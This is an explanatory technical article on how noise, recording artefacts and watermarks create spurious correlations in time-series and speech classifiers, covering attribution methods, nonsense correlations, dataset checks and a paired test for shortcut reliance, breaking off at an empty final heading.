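# Spurious correlations in time-series models: how noise and watermark-like artefacts mislead explanations and root-cause analysis

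## Spurious signals and what an explanation claims

A model that learns from labelled examples can learn to rely on any feature that correlates with the label, even one unrelated to the task. A *spurious signal* is a feature that correlates with the label in the training data for reasons that will not hold when the model is used. The best-known case comes from PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 images labelled for twenty kinds of object, which researchers used for years to rank image classifiers. About a fifth of its horse pictures carry a photographer's copyright mark at the bottom or bottom left. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, edited the mark out of a horse picture, and a classifier with excellent test scores stopped recognising the horse. They then pasted the mark onto a picture of a sports car on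 a meadow, and the classifier's output changed to "horse".

The mark was in the data by accident. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Samek and Müller, 2019), a program had collected the pictures from the photo site Flickr, where horse pictures in particular often bore a copyright stamp. The test pictures came from the same source, so the test score did not reveal that the classifier relied on the mark. Its average precision on horses (a score out of 100 for ranking horse pictures above the rest) was 80.45, compared with 81.60 for a deep neural network whose output hardly changed when the mark was removed. Lapuschkin and colleagues call the faulty behaviour "Clever Hans", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic around 1900 but in fact read the answer from the questioner's reaction, correctly in about 90 per cent of cases. The rule such a model has learned is more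 generally called a *shortcut*.

Sensor recordings can also contain something like a watermark. Suppose a factory records worn motors on one test bench and healthy motors on another, and only the first bench picks up mains hum, the steady 50 or 60 hertz tone that power lines leave in a signal. The hum is an *artefact*, a trace that recording, processing or marking leaves in the data, and a classifier can use it to sort the motors without learning anything about wear. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) created this situation deliberately by mixing a cough into every "happy" utterance, and no others, in a collection of emotional speech. The AUC for "happy", the chance that the model ranks a random happy utterance above a random other one, rose from 0.761 to 0.943.

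Spurious signals can occur in clinical speech data without anyone planting them. Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise*, cut the speech out of five medical speech collections and trained classifiers on the remaining pauses. On TORGO, a collection for detecting the motor speech disorder dysarthria, one set of features gave an F1 score (which balances misses against false alarms and has a maximum of 1) of 0.90 from the pauses and 0.87 from the full recordings. TORGO has only fifteen speakers, about three of them in the test split, so the difference between the two scores means little, but it is worrying that the pauses work at all. In a collection where every speaker stutters, Jouaiti and Ma predicted the recording site instead of a diagnosis, and the pauses alone gave 0.89. The effect was uneven across collections. On a Parkinson's collection, the same features scored 0.46 from the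 pauses and 0.74 from the full recordings.

The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives two reasons why models learn spurious features, and both fit sensor data well. Training rewards low error however the model achieves it, and models tend to learn whichever feature is easier or less noisy. A hum at a fixed frequency is very easy to learn and has little noise, while early wear is faint. In one of the survey's examples, a model that predicted product quality in sheet-metal manufacturing from sensor data relied on production speed, although the forces on the metal were what mattered.

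### Time series and the usual tasks

A time series is a list of measurements in time order, such as a heart trace, a sound file, or a day of temperatures. With several sensors, it becomes a table with one row per time step and one column per channel.

In classification, a model takes a section of a recording and outputs a label such as "worn" or "healthy". In forecasting, it takes the values up to now and predicts later ones, so the future value serves as the label. In anomaly detection, it learns what normal recordings look like, often with few or no examples of real faults, and scores how far a new recording departs from them.

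A detector trained with few fault labels can still learn shortcuts. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues, 2020) extends the horse experiment to anomaly detection, still with images. It treats horses as the anomaly and a large general image collection as normal. The highest heatmap scores were on the watermark in some pictures and on the bars and fences of show-jumping courses in others, rather than on the horses.

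### Four ways to score an input

A heatmap of this kind is a *feature attribution*, which scores each input value, time step or channel by its share in the model's output. Four methods recur throughout the literature. The example of an invented pump monitor shows how they work.

The pump has two vibration sensors. The one on the bearing reads $x_1 = y + h$, where $y$ is 1 for a worn bearing and 0 for a healthy one, and $h$ is hum from a neighbouring fan. The one on the frame picks up only the hum, $x_2 = h$. The model outputs $f(x) = x_1 - x_2$, which equals $y$. For a worn bearing with $h = 0.5$, the sensors read 1.5 and 0.5.

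The *gradient* is the slope of the output with respect to one input, at the recording in hand:

$$\phi_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

For the pump, the gradient is 1 for the bearing sensor and −1 for the frame sensor. The gradient takes little compute, but it fails where the output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show this with a one-input model whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the input does, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the slope is zero, so the gradient assigns no credit to the model's only input.

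Their remedy, *Integrated Gradients*, adds up the slopes along a straight line from a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for "nothing there", to the actual input:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The scores then sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. In the levelled-off model, the input gets its full score of 1. In the pump example, with zero as the baseline, the sensors get 1.5 and −0.5, which sum to the output of 1. The scores depend on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, work through a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), each input gets one half. With a baseline of (1, 0), the scores are 0 and 1. Both results are correct because they compare the same inputs with different baselines. For a recording, someone has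 to choose whether the baseline is silence, the average signal or the signal from a typical healthy machine.

The *Shapley value* comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. Let $v(S)$ be the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are present, and let $d$ be the number of features:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

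The Shapley value of feature $i$ is the average change in the output when that feature is added, taken over all orders in which the features can be added. If an absent sensor reads zero, the pump example again gives 1.5 and −0.5. The exact sum needs $2^d$ evaluations for $d$ features, and Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at around twenty features. One second of audio at a common sampling rate has 16,000 values, so in practice people sample the orders or group time steps.

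*Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP), the method behind the horse heatmaps, starts from the output of a neural network and hands it back layer by layer. Each neuron $j$ passes its relevance $R_j$ to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{k} z_{kj}}\,R_j$$

In the simplest version, $z_{ij}$ is the value of neuron $i$ times the weight of its connection to $j$. The total score stays constant from layer to layer, so the input scores add up to the output. The pump model amounts to a single neuron with weights 1 and −1, and its input scores are again 1.5 and −0.5.

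The methods agree here because the pump is linear. On real models they disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

### Use, association and cause

When an attribution highlights a time step or channel, a reader may conclude that the model *uses* that feature, so that the output depends on it. Or the reader may conclude that the feature is *associated* with the label, meaning that its values differ between worn and sound bearings. An engineer with a broken pump is likely to go further and conclude that the feature is a *cause*, so that changing it would change the outcome.

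Two more channels on the pump, both ignored by the model, would show how much these claims differ. One is motor current, which rises because a worn bearing drags. The other is oil pressure. A drop in pressure would ruin the bearing, but a regulator held it constant in every recording.

| Channel | The model uses it | It goes with the label | It causes wear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame sensor (hum only) | yes | no | no |
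| Motor current | no | yes | no |
| Oil pressure | no | no | yes |

The model uses the bearing sensor's reading, which is associated with the outcome but does not cause it. Putting foam under the sensor would change the reading without changing the wear on the bearing.

All four methods start from the model, so they come closest to supporting claims about what the model uses, but "use" is ambiguous. When the fan gets louder, both sensors rise together and the output stays the same, changing only if somebody edits the frame reading alone. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) raise a nearly identical case in *Explainable AI needs formalization* to question what "using a feature" means. For an audit, it is more useful to ask about *reliance*, meaning how much the output or error rate changes when only the artefact is added or removed. Switching off the fan doesn't change the output, so the pump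 model does not rely on hum, even though all four methods give the hum channel a nonzero score.

Whether a Shapley value reflects association depends partly on a setting that many users never see, which determines what the model receives in place of an absent feature. If the software fills in a reference value regardless of the other channels, motor current scores zero because the model ignores it. If the software instead averages over the values that are likely given the channels still present, motor current gets a nonzero score because it contains information about the bearing. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that neither choice is right in general. They tried both on credit risk and on biological discovery, and a different one worked better in each. Even with the averaging method, which they call true to the data, a high score does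 not prove association, since the frame sensor can keep a nonzero score under either choice.

Attributions are even less able to establish causation. Sarpong and Commey note that attributions become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, which studies rarely state and the data satisfy even more rarely. Haufe and colleagues give a medical example. A model may predict a condition from its symptom, and treating the symptom would then change the model's output but not the condition. The pump example is worse because the oil never varied, so the model could learn nothing about it and an attribution cannot show it. An engineer who reads the heatmap as a list of possible causes will inspect two vibration sensors instead of the oil.

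The three readings can be hard to separate in practice. Jouaiti and Ma computed Shapley values for TORGO and found that the top features concerned loudness. The classifier evidently used loudness, but dysarthria affects how loudly people speak, and distance to the microphone affects how loud they sound. The scores would look the same in either case. When Jouaiti and Ma brought all recordings to the same average level, the classifier still reached an F1 score of 0.83, so it did not need overall loudness. The highest Shapley values were now on variation in a vocal-tract resonance and in one measure of the spectrum, but they again do not show whether these features reflect the disorder or the room.

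### The roles an artefact can play

An artefact's effect on a model depends on how it got into the data. In the causal diagrams below, $Y$ is the label, $A$ is the artefact, $X$ is the input that carries real information about the label, and $C$ is some circumstance of the recording. An arrow means "influences". In every case $Y \rightarrow X$, because wear changes the vibration.

A **confounder** $C$ influences both the artefact and the label ($C \rightarrow A$ and $C \rightarrow Y$). In the factory, the choice of test bench determines whether there is hum and, because worn motors go to one bench, which label appears. In the horse pictures, the photographer chose the subject and stamped the mark. Strictly speaking, the confounder is the bench or the photographer, and the hum or the mark is only its trace. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out that much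 machine-learning work uses the word for the trace. The distinction matters in practice because a filter can remove the hum while the bench still leaves other traces, such as an echo.

In the **suppressor** case, $A \rightarrow X \leftarrow Y$, and $A$ and $Y$ are not linked. The hum now occurs equally often with worn and sound bearings, so it can't predict the label by itself. But it contaminates the vibration signal, and a good model needs a measurement of the hum to subtract it. The frame sensor is the suppressor here. In a medical example from Haufe and colleagues, a disease depends on blood pressure and not on age, but normal blood pressure shifts with age, so a model may need age to correct the reading.

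In a **chance correlation**, $A$ and $Y$ have no causal link or common influence but happen to line up in a finite sample. *Time Series Correlations and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) combines a theoretical argument with tests on two toy models, and finds spurious correlations far more common among simple, smooth series than among rough ones. For example, two sensors that both drift slowly upwards over a week will correlate whatever they measure. The paper recommends reporting a complexity score for each series next to the correlation. Its toy models have one complexity setting each, while real series also have seasons and sudden breaks, so the evidence better supports using the score as a warning sign than as a threshold.

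In the **novelty** case, $A \rightarrow X$ holds only after training. For example, a cable works loose in the second year and causes spikes that appear in no training recording. The model cannot have learned a shortcut from these spikes, but its output may still jump, and an attribution method may still give them high scores. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) lists novelty and visual prominence among the reasons a region might score highly. In a controlled remake of the watermark case, it reports high scores on the mark even for models trained without it. This is a good reason to give the erasing and pasting tests in the horse example more weight than the heatmap.

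The roles also need different repairs. More recordings will remove a chance correlation, but the confounded hum will stay just as predictive if they come from the same two benches. Spikes from a loose cable can be dealt with by replacing the cable or including the spikes in the training data. If an engineer sees a high score on the frame sensor, finds only fan noise there and deletes the channel, the deletion will break a working model.

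## Checking the data for noise and artefacts before training

Chance correlations appear even when nothing went wrong in the recording. Suppose an engineer has 20 recordings, ten labelled "worn" and ten "healthy", and each consists of 512 values of random noise. At any time step, the average of the ten "worn" values will differ by chance from the average of the ten "healthy" ones. Among 512 such differences, some will be large.

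### How large a chance correlation gets

If the noise is normally distributed, the correlation $r$ between one time step and the label converts into a number $t$ that follows Student's t distribution. For $n$ recordings, that distribution has $n-2$ degrees of freedom:

$$t = r\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-r^2}}, \qquad r = \frac{t}{\sqrt{n-2+t^2}}$$

To estimate the largest of the 512 correlations, take the value that a single step exceeds, in either direction, with probability 1/512. With 18 degrees of freedom, that value is $t = 3.62$, so

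$$r = \frac{3.62}{\sqrt{18 + 3.62^2}} \approx 0.65$$

Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks*, use the same conversion to find the threshold of a rank-correlation test.

A cut-off applied to the step that best separates the classes by chance would classify roughly 16 of the 20 training recordings correctly, and about half of any new ones. A linear model with a weight for every step can classify all 20 correctly because it has far more weights than recordings. Testing each step for significance doesn't help much, because about 26 of the 512 steps will pass by chance at the usual 5 per cent level, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.44.

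Adding recordings quickly reduces the problem. The same calculation gives a largest correlation of about 0.22 for 200 recordings and 0.07 for 2,000. The number of time steps matters much less, since ten times as many would raise the 0.65 only to about 0.74.

In real noise, neighbouring steps usually resemble each other, so they don't count as separate tries. If each run of eight steps moves together, there are roughly 64 tries instead of 512, and the expected largest correlation falls to about 0.53. For the same reason, sampling a smooth signal ten times faster adds steps but hardly any tries. But when one step correlates by chance, its neighbours now do too, so the engineer sees a bump several steps wide, which looks much more like a real event than an isolated step does.

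### Correlations between drifting series

The calculation also assumes that the recordings are independent. If the engineer instead cuts 20 windows from one continuous run, with the healthy windows first and the worn ones last, anything that drifts over the run, such as room temperature, will correlate with the label.

Yule (1926) gave the classic example in *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?* From 1866 to 1911, the proportion of marriages held in the Church of England had a correlation of 0.95 with the death rate. That is 6.45 standard errors from zero by the usual formula, so the odds against chance would be many millions to one. But the formula doesn't apply here, because it assumes that each year's value is independent of the previous year's, and both series fell for decades.

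Yule explained the effect with two sine curves, one a quarter of a cycle behind the other. Their correlation over a full cycle is zero. But in a short window each curve is nearly a straight line, and two straight lines correlate at +1 or −1. Short windows therefore most often give correlations near +1 or −1, the values farthest from the true correlation of zero.

Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, measured how often a standard test finds a relationship between unrelated time series. They simulated 100 pairs of independent random walks, each 50 values long. In a random walk, each value is the previous one plus a new random step. A regression test at the 5 per cent level found a relationship in about three quarters of the pairs. With five unrelated random walks as predictors, it found a relationship in 96 per cent of runs.

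A much longer record doesn't expose such flukes in random walks, although Yule expected it to. Zhu and Xie (2026), in *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks*, used distance correlation, which also picks up nonlinear relationships. It still averaged 0.50 between independent walks of 5,000 values and exceeded 0.3 in 82 per cent of pairs, but averaged 0.025 between the random steps underlying the same walks. Each random step stays in every later value of a walk, so the values that a longer record adds are not independent. Xie and Zhu show that switching to rank correlations only narrows the spread.

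A formula that Granger and Newbold take from the statistician Maurice Kendall shows what drives the effect in milder cases. If each value depends on the previous one with strength $\phi$ in one series and $\phi^*$ in the other, then over $T$ time points the variance of the correlation is approximately

$$\mathrm{var}(r) \approx \frac{1}{T}\cdot\frac{1+\phi\phi^*}{1-\phi\phi^*}$$

With both strengths at 0.9, 500 readings are worth about 52 independent ones. If either strength is zero, the extra variance disappears. A simple precaution, where the experiment allows it, is to test worn and healthy motors in random order so that the label doesn't drift. However, *Nonsense associations in Markov random fields with pairwise dependence* (Bhattacharya, Mukherjee and Ogburn, 2024) reports settings on grids and networks where dependence leaves the variance unchanged or even reduces it.

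The standard remedy is differencing, which replaces each value with its change from the previous one. It worked well on pure random walks, where Granger and Newbold found that it reduced the rate of false findings to between 2 and 10 per cent. When they added independent noise to the random walks, which made them more like a drifting sensor with measurement error, the rate after differencing was 7 to 13 per cent, about twice what it should be. They still recommended differencing as a rule of thumb, but suggested fitting models to both the original values and the changes.

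Zhu and Xie point out that differencing also changes what is being tested, because a test on changes gives no direct evidence about levels. Slow wear may be visible only as a gradual rise in level over weeks, which differencing can remove along with the drift. Differencing does not correct for confounders either. Mains hum that occurs on only one test bench remains after differencing, at the same frequency.

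Subtracting a straight-line trend is weaker still. *On spurious regressions with trending variables* (2016) tried it on Yule's two series, which made the problem famous, and the false relationship remained significant at the 1 per cent level. Modelling the dependence between successive errors brought the t-statistic down to 0.15. These results come from only one pair of series.

### The forms an artefact takes

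Artefacts from recording or processing are more systematic than chance correlations, and their form decides which tests can find them.

| Form | Example | How a test can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Single point | Spike from a loose cable | Averaging scores over long segments dilutes it |
| Interval | Cough, run of zeros | Removing one step at a time leaves its neighbours |
| Steady frequency | Mains hum | A heatmap over time spreads the score thinly over all steps |
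| Amplitude | Distance to the microphone | No region exists to mask |
| Length or silence | Trimmed beginnings | A heatmap can mark the silence without showing that its duration matters |
| Whole channel | Machine speed | Adding up scores over channels hides it |

For single points, the most useful evidence comes from experiments with injected spikes. The other forms all have cases that nobody planted.

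An interval artefact appeared in recordings for detecting replay attacks, in which someone plays a recorded voice to a speaker-verification system. *Ensemble Models for Spoofing Detection in Automatic Speaker Verification* (2019) treats runs of exact zeros as silence and removes them in both training and testing. Some models then performed poorly, which suggests that they had relied heavily on the silence.

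An artefact can be a whole channel, such as a column that someone forgot to delete. In a breast-cancer detection contest, patient numbers left in the data correlated strongly with malignancy. Production speed, which misled the sheet-metal model, is a more legitimate input because it is a real measurement of the press line. Loudness in the TORGO recordings may be an amplitude artefact.

Length is the easiest artefact to measure. ASVspoof 2019, a standard dataset for training fake-speech detectors, contains genuine and computer-generated recordings. In *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021) noticed that the genuine recordings tend to have longer silences at the beginning and end. Speech synthesisers usually produce none, because their developers trim silence from the training data.

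Müller and colleagues gave a small neural network only the duration of each recording's opening silence. It reached an equal error rate (EER, the error rate at the threshold where false alarms and misses are equally frequent) of 15.1 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. On the development set, where this duration revealed fewer of the synthesis methods, the same network's EER was 31.1 per cent.

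Stronger detectors that received the audio itself did much better, until the silence was gone:

| Detector | EER with silence | EER after trimming in training and testing |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 5.9% | 27.2% |
| CNN | 7.5% | 26.3% |
| LSTM | 8.3% | 27.3% |

Trimming silence removes its faint room and microphone noise as well as its duration. A synthesiser may fail to imitate that noise, so a detector can legitimately use it. The table therefore shows that silence mattered, while the one-input network shows that duration alone was informative. Retraining on speech without silence doesn't fully solve the problem. *The Impact of Silence on Speech Anti-Spoofing* (2023) reports that detectors retrained this way improved on the development data but still performed poorly on unfamiliar synthesis methods.

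### Alzheimer's disease in the silences

The most thorough study of a steady background artefact uses the Pitt corpus, the largest public collection of speech for detecting Alzheimer's disease. In the recordings, patients and healthy controls describe the same picture of a cookie theft in a kitchen. In *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024) split these recordings into the participant's speech, the interviewer's speech and the silences. They trained a speech model, wav2vec 2.0, separately on the full recordings, the participants' speech and the silences. They used one recording per participant, so nobody appeared in both the training and test data.

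| Collection | Accuracy, full recording | Accuracy, silences only |
|---|---|---|
| Pitt, original | 97.2% | 98.9% |
| Pitt, after noise reduction and volume normalisation | 82.0% | 63.1% |
| Mandarin recordings, same task | 81.0% | 57.3% |
| ADReSS, cleaned recordings from Pitt | 80.7% | 56.7% |

People with Alzheimer's may pause longer, so pause length could have been a legitimate clue. Liu and colleagues joined the silences into one piece, which removed most of that information, but accuracy was still nearly perfect. The Mandarin collection is a useful control because it uses the same task and its silences predict almost nothing. However, its silence test was small, with 13 recordings per round.

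The interviewer test is even stronger evidence of an artefact. Liu and colleagues trained a model on the participants' speech and tested it on the interviewers' speech from the same sessions. It classified the participant correctly in 83.1 per cent of cases, compared with 64.1 per cent for the Mandarin recordings. This gap is hard to attribute to interviewers speaking differently to patients, because that should happen in Shanghai too. Background noise that differs between patient and control sessions fits all of these results better.

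Liu and colleagues applied noise reduction and volume normalisation together, so the drop from 98.9 to 63.1 per cent doesn't show how much each contributed. The artefact may have been partly a difference in amplitude. The drop still casts doubt on earlier results. One published system had reached a reported 94.2 per cent on the original recordings, while audio-only systems had stayed below 80 per cent on the cleaned versions.

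Models trained on the cleaned recordings may generalize less well to other datasets. In *Cleaner Speech, Weaker Generalization*, Sun, Chandra and colleagues (2026) trained models on the original and cleaned versions and tested them on the Lu corpus, a separate English collection with the same picture task. Their main model did best when trained on the original recordings, with an F1 score of 0.74. Applying the same noise reduction to training and test recordings narrowed the gap between the two versions but did not close it.

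The original recordings therefore contain both a strong artefact and some information that carries over to new speakers. Cleaning seems to remove the artefact but also damage that information. Lu has only 56 recordings, and it could share some of Pitt's bias if its patients were also recorded in noisier rooms. Training a classifier on Lu's silences would be a sensible next test.

### Four checks, in order

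The easiest check is to try predicting the label without the signal, using only information such as device, site, operator, date, file length, average level, and patient age and sex. *Check Your Audio Data* (Burkhardt, 2024) describes free software that correlates a diagnosis with such variables, including some that it estimates from the audio. If a simple classifier predicts the label well from these variables, a model trained on the signal may be relying on the same information.

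COVID-19 cough detectors can learn patterns created by how participants were recruited. *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening* (2022) warns that recruiting people by their symptoms ties infection to symptoms, age and gender in ways that won't hold elsewhere. A classifier can then learn to detect symptoms that people could simply have reported, and the study found no evidence that audio classifiers improved on screening by reported symptoms. In *Sounds of COVID-19*, Han, Xia and colleagues (2021) controlled for demographics and language and obtained an AUC of 0.71, which is above chance but modest.

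A correlation with metadata isn't always spurious. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* distinguishes correlations that exist in the world from those that sampling created. Dementia is more common in older people, and whether a model should use age depends on the model's purpose. If patients are recorded in a different room from controls, however, the correlation between room and diagnosis comes only from sampling.

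A recording property can pass this check and still affect a model's predictions. In *Beyond Decodability*, Kopar, Koudounas and colleagues (2026) studied ADReSSo, another cleaned collection drawn from Pitt. In the training data, noise level did not differ significantly between patients and controls, but echo did. The researchers then added noise or echo to the recordings and counted how many predictions changed. In the most extreme comparison, which used the first layer of a speech model, synthetic noise flipped 51 per cent of predictions and synthetic echo 8 per cent. The metadata check would have flagged echo, even though noise changed far more predictions in this comparison. These flips don't prove that the model had learned noise as a shortcut, because the harshest setting made the noise as loud as the speech, which could disrupt a model that had never relied on noise.

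The second check is to train a classifier on the background alone, as Liu and colleagues did, and as Jouaiti and Ma did for five other speech collections. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) recommends it for speech because a test set from the same source can't reveal the bias, as with the horse pictures. *A Toolkit for Detecting Spurious Correlations in Speech Datasets* (Gauder, Riera and colleagues, 2026) offers software for this kind of check. A running motor has no pauses in which to record the background alone, so an engineer has to find a substitute, such as the seconds before start-up or a frequency band in which the fault cannot appear.

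This check can raise false alarms and can also miss artefacts. Silent segments may contain breathing and leftover scraps of speech that carry real signs of disease. Some artefacts also appear only when there is a signal. For example, a microphone that weakens high frequencies changes the voice but leaves little trace in a quiet pause. A score near chance therefore rules out only artefacts in the background.

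The third check is to shuffle the labels between recordings, retrain, and repeat many times. This shows what score the whole procedure reaches by chance. In the noise example, picking the best of 512 time steps after each shuffle would give about 0.65 every time, so a score of 0.65 with the real labels is not evidence of a real pattern. Shuffling also exposes mistakes in the procedure, such as using all the data to select the best time steps before setting aside a test set. That mistake keeps the test score above chance even when the labels are shuffled.

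A label-shuffling test won't expose the hum from the test bench. Shuffling breaks the labels' link to the hum as well as to wear, so the real score beats the shuffled scores whichever one the model has learned. With drifting series, shuffling individual time points causes false alarms. Zhu and Xie applied such a test to independent random walks at a nominal 5 per cent level, and it gave false positives in 94 per cent of pairs of length 100 and in all pairs of length 500 or more. The engineer should shuffle by whole machine or patient, keeping each one's recordings together.

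The last check is whether any patient's recordings appear in both the training and test sets. If a random split divides one patient's recordings between the two, a model can recognise the patient and recall the diagnosis. Little, in a 2017 exchange in *GigaScience*, describes this as confounding between identity and diagnosis. The remedy is to keep all of a patient's recordings in the same set. Chaibub Neto (2017), in *Detecting confounding due to subject identification in clinical machine learning diagnostic applications*, proposes a permutation test for the problem. The test shuffles the labels between patients, so that all of one patient's recordings still share a label. If a model trained on the shuffled labels still scores well when patients' recordings are in both sets, it must be recognising patients.

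For machines, the equivalent group is the individual motor, and windows from one continuous run also belong together. But grouping by patient or motor removes only that one shortcut. Liu and colleagues kept participants apart and still got 98.9 per cent from silence, because the new patients' recordings had the same kind of background noise. The engineer should repeat the split by device, by site and by session, testing each time on a group the model has never seen. A large drop in performance under one of these splits suggests where to look, although new sites can also make the task harder for harmless reasons.

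Splitting the data by bench doesn't work if every worn motor ran on one bench and every healthy motor on the other, because leaving out either bench leaves only one label to train on. No analysis of those recordings can separate the effects of wear from those of the bench, so the engineer has to run some worn motors on the bench used for the healthy ones before training.

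## Testing whether a model relies on a known artefact

Not every model learns to rely on an artefact that goes with the label. In one experiment, *Shortcut Learning in Binary Classifier Black Boxes* (Sahidullah, Shim and colleagues, 2026) applied telephone-style compression to ASVspoof 2019 recordings, compressing only one class in the training data and only the other class in the test data. A simple statistical detector then had an EER of about 80 per cent. An EER above 50 per cent means that a detector mostly ranks the classes the wrong way round, so this one had learned to rely on the compression. AASIST, a neural network that works on the raw waveform, stayed at about 2 per cent under the same treatment. Checking the data could not have predicted this difference, so the engineer has to test the trained model.

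### The paired test

A paired test compares the same recordings with and without the artefact. For the hum on the test bench, it has four steps:

1. Make two copies of each test recording that differ only in the hum.
2. Run the model on both copies and average the change in its output.
3. Train a control model in the same way, on data where hum and wear are unrelated, and run it on the same copies.
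4. Subtract the control's average change from the model's.

Let $f$ be the model, $g$ the control, and $x_i^{+}$ and $x_i^{-}$ the copies of recording $i$ with and without hum. The result is

$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[f(x_i^{+}) - f(x_i^{-})\big] \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[g(x_i^{+}) - g(x_i^{-})\big]$$

The first average measures how much the model relies on hum. The second measures the effect of hum on the control, which was trained without the correlation between hum and the label. The difference, $R$, is therefore the part of the model's reliance that comes from that correlation. For example, if hum raises the model's average probability of "worn" from 0.30 to 0.75, and the control's from 0.32 to 0.40, then $R = 0.45 - 0.08 = 0.37$.

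The control is necessary because an unfamiliar artefact can disturb a model that never learned it. When Sahidullah and colleagues added white noise to all the test recordings but none of the training recordings, the AASIST detector had an EER of 14.7 per cent, compared with 4.1 per cent when all recordings had noise. Someone who saw only the 14.7 per cent might wrongly conclude that the detector had learned to use the noise as a shortcut. When the noise was added only to one class in training and only to the other in testing, the EER was over 99 per cent.

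The disturbance can be much larger. Yong, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Audio Deepfake Detection under Audio Watermarking*, took seven detectors trained on ASVspoof 2019 and added an inaudible watermark to the test recordings. On a later collection, ASVspoof 2021 LA, the equal error rates rose from between 2 and 11 per cent to between 29 and 31 per cent, although no detector had learned the mark as a shortcut. On three of the other four collections, most of the changes were under two percentage points. Such similar error rates from seven quite different detectors are odd, and may be due to how the ASVspoof 2021 LA files were processed.

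Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Audio Watermarking on Audio Anti-Spoofing Countermeasures*, found a far smaller effect on the same collection. They watermarked three quarters of it with a mixture of nine methods, and the EER of a detector that Yong and colleagues also tested rose only from 3.0 to 3.7 per cent. The engineer therefore has to run the control on the same recordings with the same artefact, because the effect of an artefact on a model that has not learned it is hard to predict.

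Error rates can take the place of outputs in the formula, but an error rate doesn't show why the classes moved. Sahidullah and colleagues therefore fitted a regression to the scores themselves. In their model, the gap between the average scores of genuine and fake speech is

$$\text{gap} = \begin{cases} d + 2\beta & \text{if the artefact goes with the same class as in training} \\ d - 2\beta & \text{if it goes with the other class} \end{cases}$$

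where $d$ is the ordinary separation between the classes and $\beta$ is the effect of the learned correlation. For AASIST and white noise, $d$ was 0.50 and $\beta$ was 0.60 on standardised scores. The gap is then 1.70 with the familiar correlation and −0.70 with the reversed one, and the negative sign corresponds to an EER above 50 per cent. For loudness normalisation, $\beta$ was only 0.01.

### Watermarks on synthetic speech

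Some speech generators add an inaudible watermark to everything they produce, so that others can recognise it as synthetic. Chatterbox, an open-source generator from Resemble AI, uses a watermark called PerTh. Human speech normally has no such watermark, so a detector trained on both human and watermarked synthetic speech can learn to find the watermark instead of the flaws of synthetic speech.

Müller and Debus (2026) ran the paired test on this case in *The Watermark Shortcut*. They trained two AASIST detectors on ASVspoof 2019 with identical settings, after trimming the silence from both ends of every recording because silence is a known shortcut in that dataset. For one detector, they put PerTh on every fake in the training data and left the genuine speech alone. The other was a control trained without marks. They tested both on versions of the same 71,237 recordings and averaged the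 results over three training runs.

| Test recordings | EER, control | EER, trained on marked fakes |
|---|---|---|
| Only fakes marked | 10.7% | 0.7% |
| Nothing marked | 13.8% | 31.2% |
| Only genuine speech marked | 16.4% | 74.6% |
| Everything marked | 12.9% | 17.4% |

The detector's EER of 0.7 per cent would have looked excellent if the developers had tested it only on data like its training data. Removing the mark from the fakes raised its EER by 30.5 points and the control's by 3.1, so 27.4 points of the increase can be attributed to the shortcut. Adding the mark to genuine speech, with the fakes unmarked, raised the two EERs by 43.4 and 2.6 points, a difference of 40.8.

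The control's EER ranges from 10.7 to 16.4 per cent, although Müller and Debus write that it barely moves. The control detected fakes slightly better when they carried the watermark, and made more errors when genuine speech carried it. PerTh seems to make speech sound a little more synthetic, even to a detector that wasn't trained on it. The subtraction removes that effect, which would otherwise count as part of the shortcut.

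The EER hides a problem in the last row of the table because it sets a new threshold for each test, whereas a detector in use has one fixed threshold. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, the detector trained on marked fakes called 58 per cent of marked genuine recordings fake, compared with 0.3 per cent for the control. The 58 per cent rate was the same whether or not the fakes in the test were also marked. The detector trained on marked fakes also missed 80 per cent of unmarked fakes, while the control missed 37 per cent. An engineer should therefore report false alarms and misses at the threshold the plant uses, alongside the EER.

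The shortcut also harmed performance on unmarked data. On two other collections, ASVspoof 2021 LA and a set of recordings from the internet, the EER was about nine percentage points higher than the control's. Two architectures besides AASIST, Nes2Net and TCM-ADD, had the same problem. Their EERs were 0.3 and 0.5 per cent with marked fakes, 20.2 and 21.9 per cent with nothing marked, and 80.3 and 67.0 per cent with only genuine speech marked. Their controls' EERs stayed between 5.4 and 10.8 per cent in all three conditions.

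In this experiment, every fake recording in the training data had the mark and no genuine recording did. Real training data are usually more mixed, so these figures are probably near the upper end of such a shortcut's effect.

### A commercial detector

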